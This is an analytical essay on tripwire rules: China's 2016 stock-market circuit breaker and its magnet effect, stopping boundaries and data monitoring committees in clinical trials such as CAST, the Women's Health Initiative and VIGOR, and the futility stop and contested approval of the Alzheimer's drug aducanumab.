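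Optimists foresee this and start cutting back earlier. This lowers the price throughout the day and makes it more volatile near the threshold, so the price reaches the closing threshold more often than it would without the rule. The effect is negligible far from the threshold. Surprisingly, it is stronger when pessimists own little. If they owned half the wealth, the price would start at about 95 and could fall by only 5.

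The early draft treated a halt as a loss for investors because it stops them from sharing risk. But in a later abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes, the overall effect can be good or bad, depending on how much trading is risk sharing and how much is irrational speculation. In a market full of small speculators, as China's was, a halt might do some good even while it draws prices down.

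A tripwire can therefore bring on the event it guards against if people's attempts to escape the response push the signal toward the threshold. Shareholders who fear a market closure have to sell before it happens, which pushes prices closer to the threshold, whereas a factory operator who fears a shutdown over excess emissions has to move away from the threshold by emitting less.

### Looking for the effect in the data

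Jian and colleagues examined minute-by-minute trading in Chinese stock index futures. They found sudden price jumps in 0.48% of minutes in the ten trading days before the rule began and in 1.60% of minutes under the rule, when the average jump was also more than twice as large. This comparison proves little, because the market was calm before the rule and falling under it. Their better evidence is that, during the four days the rule was in force, each percentage point the CSI 300 moved closer to the 5% threshold added about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a jump in the next minute. They found no such pattern in an earlier period when the index moved just as far but no rule existed.

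They did not find that prices became more likely to fall near the threshold, or that ordinary volatility rose. The result for jumps is based on ten events, and it disappears in futures on one of the three indexes they studied. One of the four researchers worked for the Shenzhen exchange's research institute. Because they left out everything after the first halt on each day, their study cannot explain the most suspicious part of the episode, the rush from 5% to 7%.

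Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, studied both thresholds using more than 30 million observations of trading in individual companies. They found that share prices tended to fall further as the market approached either threshold. The effect was stronger at 7%, where a seller who was too slow would be unable to trade for the rest of the day instead of for 15 minutes. The effect remained after they accounted for the limits on single shares and for traders who sell because prices are falling. But all the observations come from the same two days, so they amount to far fewer than 30 million independent tests.

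Evidence from other markets is mixed. The published version of the model, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), includes a test on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. They found that volatility and trading volume rose as the index approached a threshold, with volatility rising fastest at the end, according to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. But big falls are volatile even without a circuit breaker, and the American exchanges' own working group saw no rush to sell in March 2020. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. Prices moved faster just before the halts, but trading volume fell in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to sell. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that market-wide halts made trading rougher just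 after reopening but brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most.

China's price limits on single shares don't seem to have had the same magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite. A Chinese-language preprint, *从我国股市磁吸效应看熔断机制的适用性*, found no magnet effect in detailed trading data from 2015, although a falling index strengthened whatever pull there was. The difference between single-share limits and a market-wide closure makes some sense, because an investor who cannot sell one share can usually raise cash by selling another, which a market-wide closure prevents. The magnet effect was probably real at the 7% threshold, but the case for it is much weaker for short halts.

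### What else was pushing prices down

Investors had another reason to sell that week. In July 2015 the CSRC had banned large shareholders from selling for six months, and the ban was due to end on Friday, January 8. *Black debut as China markets suspend business after 7 per cent fall* (Xie and Yiu, 2016) reported that investors were already worried about this on Monday. The CSRC called the fear exaggerated, saying that these shareholders' sales through ordinary exchange trading amounted to only about 0.7% of the value of tradable shares.

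On Thursday, right after the market closed early, the regulator announced a softer limit to replace the ban. Large shareholders who wanted to sell through ordinary trading would have to announce it 15 trading days ahead, and could sell no more than 1% of a company every three months. The circuit breaker was suspended the same day. *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism, highlighting continued financial policy uncertainty* (Jackson, 2016) reports that the CSI 300 rose 2.04% on Friday. Nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to relief about the halts and how much to relief about the sales.

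The relief was brief, and prices could evidently fall without a circuit breaker. When the rule was suspended, Shanghai shares had lost 12% since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. *P2P在风雨之后能否见彩虹* (Yang, 2016) reports that the loss had reached 18% by the end of the second week.

Some sellers were acting on their own tripwires. Many Chinese private funds had agreed with their investors to liquidate if their holdings fell below a certain value. According to Langer's collection of reports from that day, one Shanghai firm that managed about 300 million yuan ($45.5 million) had to sell everything on Thursday morning. Such a fund sells because the price has dropped, regardless of what it expects the exchange to do.

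Analysts quoted at the time blamed the narrow gap between the thresholds for how quickly the market twice fell the last two percentage points, and their explanation is plausible. The first two American thresholds are six points apart. The S&P 500 triggered halts on four days in March 2020 and went on to lose more than 9% on three of them, so a two-point gap like China's would have closed the American market early on all three. The Chinese halt also gave investors 15 minutes to realize that another two-point drop would stop trading until the next day.

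The 10% limits on single shares may also have made sellers hurry. A share at its limit often has no buyers left, so on a day when the whole index was down 5%, holders of the weaker shares had to sell before their shares hit the limit and before the circuit breaker closed the market. But Xiang and Lu's result suggests that the prospect of a market-wide closure increased selling independently of the share limits.

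### Nerve, or a sensible correction?

The CSRC seems to have lost its nerve. On Tuesday it asked for patience and promised to improve the rule with experience, but by Thursday night it had suspended the rule, having seen only two bad days. The magnet effect was already known, since Subrahmanyam's paper was more than twenty years old.

Yet the rule deserved to go, at least in that form. Good evidence that closing the market at 7% speeds up selling would have justified changing the rule even in a quiet year, whereas convenient excuses for undoing a tripwire usually would not. Waiting for investors to adjust might not have helped either. The market reached the first threshold much sooner on the second day, and then the second threshold almost at once. Investors may have learned to sell earlier, though two days with different news are too little evidence to be sure.

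The CSRC was wrong to withdraw more of the circuit breaker than the evidence justified. It could have kept the 15-minute halt and raised the threshold for closing the market to a 15% or 20% fall, which an ordinary bad day would not reach. South Korea's exchange has kept a roughly similar rule after it was triggered repeatedly.

Counting past price swings would have revealed part of the problem before the launch. From the start of June to early September 2015, the CSI 300 rose or fell by 5% 20 times, and half of those days ended up with moves of more than 7%, according to a Bloomberg report reposted in Fuller Treacy Money's *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks*. Under the new rule, the market would have closed early about ten times in little more than three months. Closing that often gives people good reason to leave the market early, even if the designers wrote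 the rule for such a summer.

Even this count probably underestimated how often falls would trigger the breaker. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that estimates based on prices recorded without a circuit breaker can be far too low, because nobody was selling to avoid being caught by a halt. For the same reason, a rehearsal could not have shown how often the breaker would fire. In its *Notice Of Adding Section 5 Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2015), the Shanghai Stock Exchange told firms to get their systems ready, but checking that software works does not show how frightened people will trade. A live trial of the short halt alone, with the closure left for later, would have shown how trading changed as the index approached the 5% threshold, and each halt would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes.

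Hui Chen, who led the work on the model, thinks China should have set wider thresholds than the American ones because its share prices normally move more. Chen also told Vereckey that price alone is a poor signal and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, which uses another model, suggests that tying the halt to volatility instead of price would weaken the magnet effect. Either signal would make the halt harder to anticipate, and so harder to sell ahead of. But traders can check a 7% fall for themselves. If the halt depended on whether trading had become disorderly, they could dispute that with the regulator while losing money.

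## Stopping rules and independent monitoring committees in clinical trials

Researchers who test a drug on thousands of patients have some results long before the last patient finishes. If the drug is clearly saving lives or causing deaths, they should stop the trial. But early results fluctuate by chance, and the people running a trial usually hope for a particular answer. Researchers therefore set a numerical threshold for stopping in advance, and a small committee of outsiders sees the results and advises the sponsor, the company or public body responsible for the trial.

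This tripwire leaves room for judgment, unlike a stock exchange's automatic circuit breaker. The committee may recommend stopping the trial before the results reach the threshold, or continuing after they pass it, and the sponsor makes the final decision.

### Why early looks need a rule

Suppose two treatments are equally good. By convention, researchers declare a difference when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so a single test at the end of the trial has a 5% chance of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports that if researchers instead run five equally spaced tests as the data accumulate, and stop at the first that meets this threshold, the false positive rate rises to about 14%. With ten tests it is 19%. The rate for five tests is lower than the 23% that five unrelated tests would give because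 successive tests in one trial share much of their data.

Many researchers were taking this risk. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had already analyzed interim results. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Pocock used a lymphoma trial to show how a stopping rule can change a trial's conclusion. By the end, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. Chance would produce such a gap about 4% of the time, which meets the usual 5% threshold. But if the researchers had planned five looks at the data, the threshold at each look would have had to be 1.58% to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Under that rule, the result was interesting but inconclusive.

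### How stopping boundaries work

Statisticians usually express an interim result as a Z-score, the observed difference divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. For a single test, the conventional 5% threshold is a Z-score of 1.96 in either direction. A stopping boundary requires a more extreme Z-score at early looks at the data. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give these values for a trial with five looks.

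| Look | Share of data collected | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 2.413 | 3 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 2.413 | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 2.413 | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 2.413 | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 2.413 | 1.96 |

The O'Brien-Fleming value at look i is 4.562 divided by the square root of i. A useless drug would pass the first value about once in 400,000 trials. The last value is barely above 1.96, so a trial that runs to the end loses very little by having looked early. In one of the lecture's examples, a trial needs 165 patients in each group without interim looks. With four looks, it needs 168 with an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary and 195 with a Pocock type, which Pocock recommends against using.

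The Haybittle-Peto rule is the easiest to remember and works regardless of when the looks take place, but it has an odd flaw. A trial with a Z-score of 2.9 at the fourth look must continue, yet it counts as a success if the evidence then weakens to 2.0 by the fifth look.

The O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock values assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, which is awkward for a committee of busy people. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the permitted false positive rate as a budget that the trial spends as information comes in. The most popular spending rule is

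α*(t) = 2 × {1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)}

where t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, and Φ(z) is the probability that chance alone gives a Z-score below z. The result, α*(t), is the total chance of a false claim of benefit that the trial may have used up by that point. It is zero at the start and 2.5% at the end.

A trial of AZT shows how this works at a single look. Researchers in France and the United States planned to study 636 pairs of mothers and infants to find out whether AZT would stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. When they knew the HIV status of 363 infants, 13 in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The information fraction was 363/636, or 0.57, for which the formula allows a total error of 2 × {1 − Φ(2.97)}, or about 0.3%. If nobody had looked at the data before, the boundary is the Z-score that chance exceeds 0.3%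 of the time, which is about 2.75. The trial's Z-score was 4.03, well past the boundary, and the monitoring board recommended offering AZT to all the women in the trial.

Later boundaries depend on how much of the budget earlier looks have used. In a trial planned for 200 deaths, with looks after 58 and 110 deaths and at the end, the boundaries are Z-scores of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. The committee need not fix the dates of its looks in advance, but it must not choose them in response to the results. Otherwise, someone who saw a Z-score just short of the boundary could call an extra meeting the following week, hoping that chance results in the meantime would push the score over it.

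### The monitoring committee

Independent monitoring committees date from a 1967 report to the US National Heart Institute by a group led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg. Large trials at many hospitals were becoming common. The group recommended that experts with no part in a trial review its progress and that sponsors have a way to end it early.

A data monitoring committee, or data and safety monitoring board, now typically has three to nine outside members. Most are doctors, with one or two statisticians and an ethicist. The committee meets once or twice a year. A charter agreed at the start sets out the committee's duties, its meetings, who may see which data, and the stopping boundaries. Members should have no financial or professional stake in the result.

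According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the committee is often the only group that sees unblinded results, which show which treatment each patient received, while a trial is running. Pocock's scientific reason for this secrecy was that doctors who hear of an interesting but unproven difference may start treating or recruiting patients differently, which spoils the trial. Secrecy also protects the committee, because a sponsor has no reason to start lobbying if it does not know the results are close to a stopping boundary.

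The committee only makes recommendations, which the sponsor can reject. According to the University of Washington lecture, sponsors "almost always" accept them, but this is a lecturer's impression rather than a survey result. Even if it were exact, it would be weak reassurance, because most recommendations are to carry on as planned, which sponsors can easily accept. How often sponsors accept an unwelcome recommendation to stop matters more, and outsiders seldom learn about the ones they reject.

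A sponsor that rejects such advice does take a risk, since it must keep giving patients a treatment that its own advisers think they should not have. Some trials also make the advice harder to reject. The protocol of a Dutch gout trial, *Urate-lowering therapy following a treat-to-target continuation strategy*, requires the sponsor to send the ethics committee any board advice it does not follow, along with its reasons. But that board has little independence, since three of its five members are researchers on the trial and the other two work at the hospital that sponsors it.

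### A heart rhythm trial that found the opposite of what doctors expected

In the 1980s, many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Patients with these irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed bound to help. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with placebos. Its sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), planned to enroll 4,400 patients. Only people whose irregular beats had already responded to one of the drugs could take part, and some doctors thought it unethical to give them a placebo.

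The investigators were so confident of benefit that they planned to test only for it. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, reports that in March 1987, three months before enrollment began, the monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a matching boundary for harm. Members called the harm boundary advisory because they did not want it to bind them.

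In September 1988 the board saw its first results. It had chosen to see the groups only as X and Y to stay objective, and it didn't ask which was which. In group X, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in group Y. The difference was large enough to cross the harm boundary if Y was the drug group. But these 22 events were only about 5% of the number expected in the trial, and the board decided to wait six months.

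The committee's caution was partly justified, because hospitals had not yet reported every event. Complete data would have shown 10 events against 22, which fell short of the boundary. The University of Washington lecture criticizes the blinding more harshly, arguing that preconceptions most influence members who do not know which group took the drug, because they spend their time debating what they would do in either case.

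The trend worsened over the winter. On March 2, 1989, the board learned in a conference call that the patients who were dying were the ones on the drugs. Members asked the trial's staff to check the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported events. When the board met in April, the Z-score for harm was −3.22, past the boundary of −2.97, even though the trial had collected only about 16% of the expected information.

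Encainide and flecainide accounted for the excess deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients assigned to these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The board recommended dropping both drugs and notified NHLBI the same day, and the investigators heard the next day. Drug regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden, where the trial had clinics, also heard immediately. A public warning quickly followed because many patients outside the trial were taking the drugs.

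The board let the moricizine comparison continue because few patients had taken that drug and their results looked slightly favorable. The new design added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment, when everyone in the original trial had received an active drug. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks. Conditional power, the chance that the main comparison would eventually show a benefit, had fallen below 10%, and the board recommended stopping that comparison too.

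The board had set its harm boundary when few people expected to need it. Without one, members who had believed in the drugs would have had to decide how many deaths justified stopping the trial with the death counts already in front of them. It also helped that the sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell.

### The hormone trial of 2002

NHLBI also sponsored the Women's Health Initiative, which included a trial of estrogen plus progestin in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. Doctors widely believed that hormone pills protected women from heart disease after menopause. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) cites observational studies suggesting that users had a 40% to 50% lower risk. The trial was due to run until 2005.

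*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the monitoring board prepared for its decision. Statisticians made up sets of results that the trial might show after collecting two thirds of its data, and each board member said whether they would stop, continue or be unable to decide. The statisticians then wrote stopping boundaries that matched these answers. The exercise let members discover their disagreements before they had a real decision to make.

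The final plan required less evidence for harm than for benefit because the volunteers were healthy. The results would trigger a discussion of stopping for harm only if a specific disease crossed its own boundary and a "global index", which counted each woman's first serious illness or death, had a Z-score below −1.

From late 1999 the board saw small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but none crossed a boundary. In 2000 and again in 2001 it had the participants told about these risks while the trial continued. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007) reports that the board's members deliberated for several years over what to recommend. Warning the women was a useful intermediate step because the board could take it on weaker evidence than it would need to end the trial.

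In the spring of 2002, the breast cancer result crossed its boundary, with a Z-score of −3.19 against a limit of −2.32. The global index stood at −1.62. Two more months of data weakened the breast cancer result to −2.92, still past the limit. On May 31 the board recommended stopping, and NHLBI's director, who was at the meeting, accepted. NHLBI (2002) announced the decision on July 9. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were about 8 more breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 7 more cases of heart disease than on placebo. There were also 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

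The decision to stop depended on how the test weighted cancers by when they occurred. The designers expected hormones to take years to cause cancer, so their test gave little weight to cancers in the first years after a woman joined, and full weight only after ten. An ordinary unweighted test gave a Z-score of −2.05, which would not have crossed the boundary. Critics later questioned whether the breast cancer finding was real, partly because the main published analysis used the unweighted method. But the board had approved the weighted test in early 1998, so nobody could reasonably accuse the board of picking a test to get the answer it wanted.

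A parallel trial of estrogen alone continued in women who had had a hysterectomy. In November 2003 its stroke result (−2.54) was close to the stopping boundary (−2.79), and the board could not agree on what to do. NHLBI asked a separate committee to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004. A sponsor's final authority can therefore lead to an earlier stop as well as a later one.

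### The Vioxx trial

Merck's VIGOR trial, which began in 1999, is a less encouraging case. It compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck wanted to show that Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding in the stomach and gut, and patients taking it had about half as many of these problems.

In November 1999 the monitoring committee learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The committee voted to continue the trial. In December the risk on Vioxx was still about twice as high as on naproxen, and the committee again voted to continue, but asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of heart problems.

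The decision had some justification, since naproxen might have been protecting the heart, as aspirin does, and the trial had no placebo group to settle the question. Still, if each of the 120 patients was equally likely to have been in either group, a split of 79 to 41 has a Z-score of about 3.5, which would have crossed a Haybittle-Peto boundary. CAST's board had insisted on a boundary for harm before the first patient enrolled, whereas VIGOR's committee had to ask for a plan to analyze heart problems after seeing them.

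Documents from later lawsuits showed that the committee's chair and the chair's spouse owned about $70,000 of Merck shares. The chair also agreed to do paid consulting for Merck around the time the trial ended. This does not prove that money affected the votes, and the other members voted too. But the committee's decision to continue would have been much easier to believe if the committee had no stake in the result.

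Merck's separate analysis stopped counting heart problems a month before the trial stopped counting stomach problems, so the November 2000 article reporting the trial listed 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group instead of 20, compared with 4 in the naproxen group. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

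### A committee that went over the sponsor's head

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to February 17. The monitoring board had seen more recent data that put effectiveness at between 69% and 74%, and it wrote to the company to complain that the announcement was potentially misleading.

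The board also sent its letter to the federal agencies backing the trial. Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases published a statement about the board's concerns. Two days later, AstraZeneca released a fuller analysis, based on 190 cases, that found an effectiveness of 76%.

The board could do this because it did not answer to AstraZeneca alone. The National Institutes of Health had set it up to oversee several government-backed vaccine trials, so its members could write to a public body and did not depend on one company for their positions. Members of a committee that reports only to its sponsor would have to resign or break confidentiality to raise concerns elsewhere. The correction was small, though, and the public quarrel may have damaged confidence in the vaccine more than an error of three percentage points would have.

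### What regulators require in 2026

American regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, under a rule cited in Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). For other trials, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers advice in guidance dating from 2006. A proposed replacement, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a draft in July 2026. Under the draft, a committee's main duty is still to recommend to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024).

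Regulators and drug companies agree on international guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The ICH adopted a new version of its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), in January 2025, and the FDA published it as final guidance that September, according to The CRC Toolkit. Under this guideline, too, the committee advises and the sponsor decides. The ICH adopted an annex on newer kinds of trial on June 3, 2026, according to Becaris Publishing's *ICH E6(R3) Annex 2 adopted*.

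A separate guideline, E20, covers trials that change according to a plan as data accumulate, including those that may stop early. The ICH endorsed a draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for public consultation. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) was still a draft in May 2026.

None of this makes a boundary binding. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, advise committees to treat boundaries as one piece of information among several. Publication standards provide some accountability afterwards. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) asks researchers to explain interim analyses and stopping guidelines in their trial reports, which lets readers check whether a stop followed the plan.

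### Do early stops exaggerate the benefit?

When a trial stops early because a drug looks very effective, chance has often exaggerated the effect. In 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but were not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials showed that a drug cut deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically show a cut of 43%. The gap was largest in trials with few events, and it was no smaller in trials with a formal stopping rule.

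Statisticians replied that this comparison overstates the problem, because trials that continue after a chance to stop are a biased sample too. Suppose a drug's true benefit is 10. Each half of a trial measures either 4 or 16, with equal probability, and the researchers stop halfway if they see 16. Half of all trials then stop and report 16. The others combine the 4 from their first half with either a 4 or a 16 from the second, so they report 7 on average. The stopped trials overstate the benefit by 6, but comparing them with the completed ones makes the error look like 9. Averaging all the trials, weighted by number of patients, gives exactly 10.

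The reply is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor whose only evidence is one trial reporting 16. High early boundaries limit the damage because they prevent most stops based on a handful of patients. Researchers can also correct the estimate afterwards, and *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* demonstrates several ways to do so for a trial with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. Not every early result shrinks, either. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke, which stopped enrolling after results from 174 of 690 planned patients. The estimated odds ratio was 2.24 at that point and 2.28 once the researchers had included all 221 patients who had already joined, though 47 extra patients are too few to test the estimate well.

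Stopping a trial early for harm can exaggerate the measured effect in the same way, and it has other drawbacks. Hormone prescriptions fell steeply after 2002, including among younger women who wanted relief from menopausal symptoms. The Women's Health Initiative, however, had set out to test whether hormones prevent disease in women who were, on average, 63 years old.

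## The Alzheimer's drug trials stopped for futility and then revived

Researchers also stop trials when a drug seems to be doing nothing, as Biogen did in March 2019 with two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Seven months later it announced that one of the trials had succeeded, and in 2021 the FDA approved the drug. Stopping the trials was probably a mistake, but that doesn't show that the drug works.

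### How a futility rule works

Under a futility rule, researchers stop a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Ciolino and colleagues explain that this saves money and spares patients the burden of taking part. However, the rule can also stop a trial that would have succeeded.

Many futility rules use conditional power, the chance that the finished trial will succeed, given the data so far. *Interim analysis incorporating short‐ and long‐term binary endpoints* gives the usual formula. With the conventional threshold for success, a Z-score of 1.96, it becomes

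conditional power = 1 − Φ((1.96 − E)/√(1 − t))

where t is the fraction of the data collected so far and E is the Z-score that the statisticians expect at the end. To work out E, they have to assume something about patients whose results they haven't seen.

Suppose a trial is half finished with a Z-score of 1.5. The first half of the data contributes 1.5 × √0.5, or 1.06, to the final score. The second half might add a lot to that or nothing.

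| Assumption about the second half | Expected final Z-score | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works as well as the designers hoped* | 2.68 | 85% |
| The trend so far continues | 2.12 | 59% |
| The drug has no effect | 1.06 | 10% |

*In a trial that began with a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

A rule that stops trials below 20% would end this one only under the most pessimistic assumption, so the assumption can matter more than the threshold.

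### One forecast for two trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. In 2015 Biogen began testing it in twin trials called ENGAGE and EMERGE. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Biogen employees, describes the design. The trials gave 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main measure was how far each patient's score on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning had worsened after 78 weeks.

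Biogen planned a futility analysis once about half the patients had had time to finish. The trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The statisticians would forecast each trial's remaining results from the average effect in the two trials combined. Biogen reasoned that trials with the same design should give similar results, and that pooling works better than separate forecasts when differences between the trials are small or moderate.

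Pooling works badly when the trials' results diverge. If the trial in the example above were pooled with a second trial of the same design and size that had a Z-score of −1.5, their average effect would be zero. The statisticians would then assume that the drug does nothing for the remaining patients, and conditional power in the better trial would drop from 59% to 10%.

In the data up to December 26, 2018, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. A forecast that pooled the two trials met the futility criteria, the independent monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on March 21, 2019. The company later forecast each trial separately, using only that trial's data. The high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and none in ENGAGE, so by that calculation the trials should have continued.

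The forecast also assumed that the drug's effect would stay the same over time, although Biogen had changed the dose. In March 2017 it raised the high dose from 6 to 10 milligrams per kilogram for the roughly two thirds of participants who carried a gene variant that makes brain swelling from the drug more likely. If a higher dose works better, later patients should do better than earlier ones, and a forecast based on the earlier ones will be too pessimistic. EMERGE had started a month later than the other trial and enrolled more of its patients after the change. Biogen had time to account for this, since it finalized its statistical plan in September 2018, according to the FDA's decision memo (2021). The biostatistician Scott Emerson would have dropped the futility analysis altogether. In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, Emerson (2022) also points out that the rule was not binding, so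 Biogen could have examined the results more closely before accepting the advice to stop.

The trials had continued for 12 weeks after the December cutoff, and the futility analysis had left out all participants who had not yet had time to finish. Adding the missing results gave Biogen 65.2% more observations.

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline, data to December 26, 2018 | 18% less | 15% more |
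| Conditional power from the trial's own data | 59% | 0% |
| Decline, data to March 20, 2019 | 22% less | 2% more |
| Chance of a difference this large if the drug does nothing | 1.2% | 83% |

On October 22, 2019, Biogen announced that it would seek approval after all (Bigica, 2019, *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive*). Even in EMERGE the benefit was small. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35.

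### From the reversal to the withdrawal

Biogen had been discussing the data with the FDA since the spring. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month inquiry by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, documents at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. The agency and the company also wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, which the FDA had previously done only for cancer drugs.

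The advisers met on November 6, 2020. The FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. The FDA asked the advisers whether EMERGE, with support from other studies, could serve as the primary evidence that the drug works. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was undecided. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) reported that the advisers also accused the agency of bias in how it presented the analyses.

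The FDA usually follows its advisers. In April 2021 an internal expert council also gave unfavorable feedback, and within three weeks the agency switched to a different legal route, accelerated approval. This route lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA chose the reduction in amyloid plaques, which aducanumab had clearly achieved in both trials. The head of the FDA's biostatistics office objected that the evidence didn't support any kind of approval, but the agency approved the drug as Aduhelm on June 7, 2021.

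This change of measure is harder to defend than the reanalysis of EMERGE. At the November meeting, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a stand-in for benefit. The FDA had written in its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's that the evidence was not yet reliable enough to do so. It did not consult the advisers again. The ENGAGE results were also a reason for caution, since the high dose removed plaques without slowing decline.

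In its memo, the FDA conceded that using accelerated approval to rescue a failed trial is typically inappropriate, but argued that this case was different because EMERGE had shown a benefit. It also pointed to other amyloid antibodies, for which larger reductions in plaque were associated with slower decline. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce note that in 2022 one such antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people, while another, gantenerumab, failed in two trials.

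Three advisers resigned over the approval. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it, but several large hospitals and insurers refused the drug. Aduhelm earned $3 million in 2021. In April 2022, Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen gave up the drug in early 2024, citing financial concerns (update to Gutis, 2020, *Aducanumab Setback?*). It planned to stop supplying patients that November. It also planned to end the confirmatory trial in May (Pink Sheet, *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*).

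### A bad rule or a convenient discovery?

Biogen blames the futility rule, and there is good evidence for this. The trials had already diverged when the statisticians pooled them, and a 59% forecast chance of success is no reason to stop. The 20% threshold also made it easy to abandon a drug. Emerson would have stopped at the halfway point only if conditional power was below 1.5% in both trials. The flaw was also worth fixing before any results came in, since a statistician who had imagined one trial going well and the other badly would be unlikely to average them.

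Even so, separate forecasts might not have saved the trials, because Emerson found the rule stated in two ways. One version stopped the trials if the chance that both would succeed was below 20%. With forecasts of 59% and 0%, that chance is zero, so the trials would stop. The other version stopped them only if each trial's chance of success was below 20%, so with a 59% forecast for one trial, both would continue. People can easily overlook such a difference until a lot of money depends on how the rule is read.

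The less charitable reading is that Biogen, which estimated that Aduhelm could bring in as much as $18 billion a year, searched the stopped trials for a reason to go on. It also had two chances at a positive result. If a drug does nothing, a single trial has a 1.2% chance of showing a difference as large as EMERGE's, and the chance that at least one of two trials will do so is 1 − 0.988², or about 2.4%. That is still fairly low, so luck alone is not an obvious explanation for EMERGE. But regulators normally want two successful trials, and Biogen had one success and one failure.

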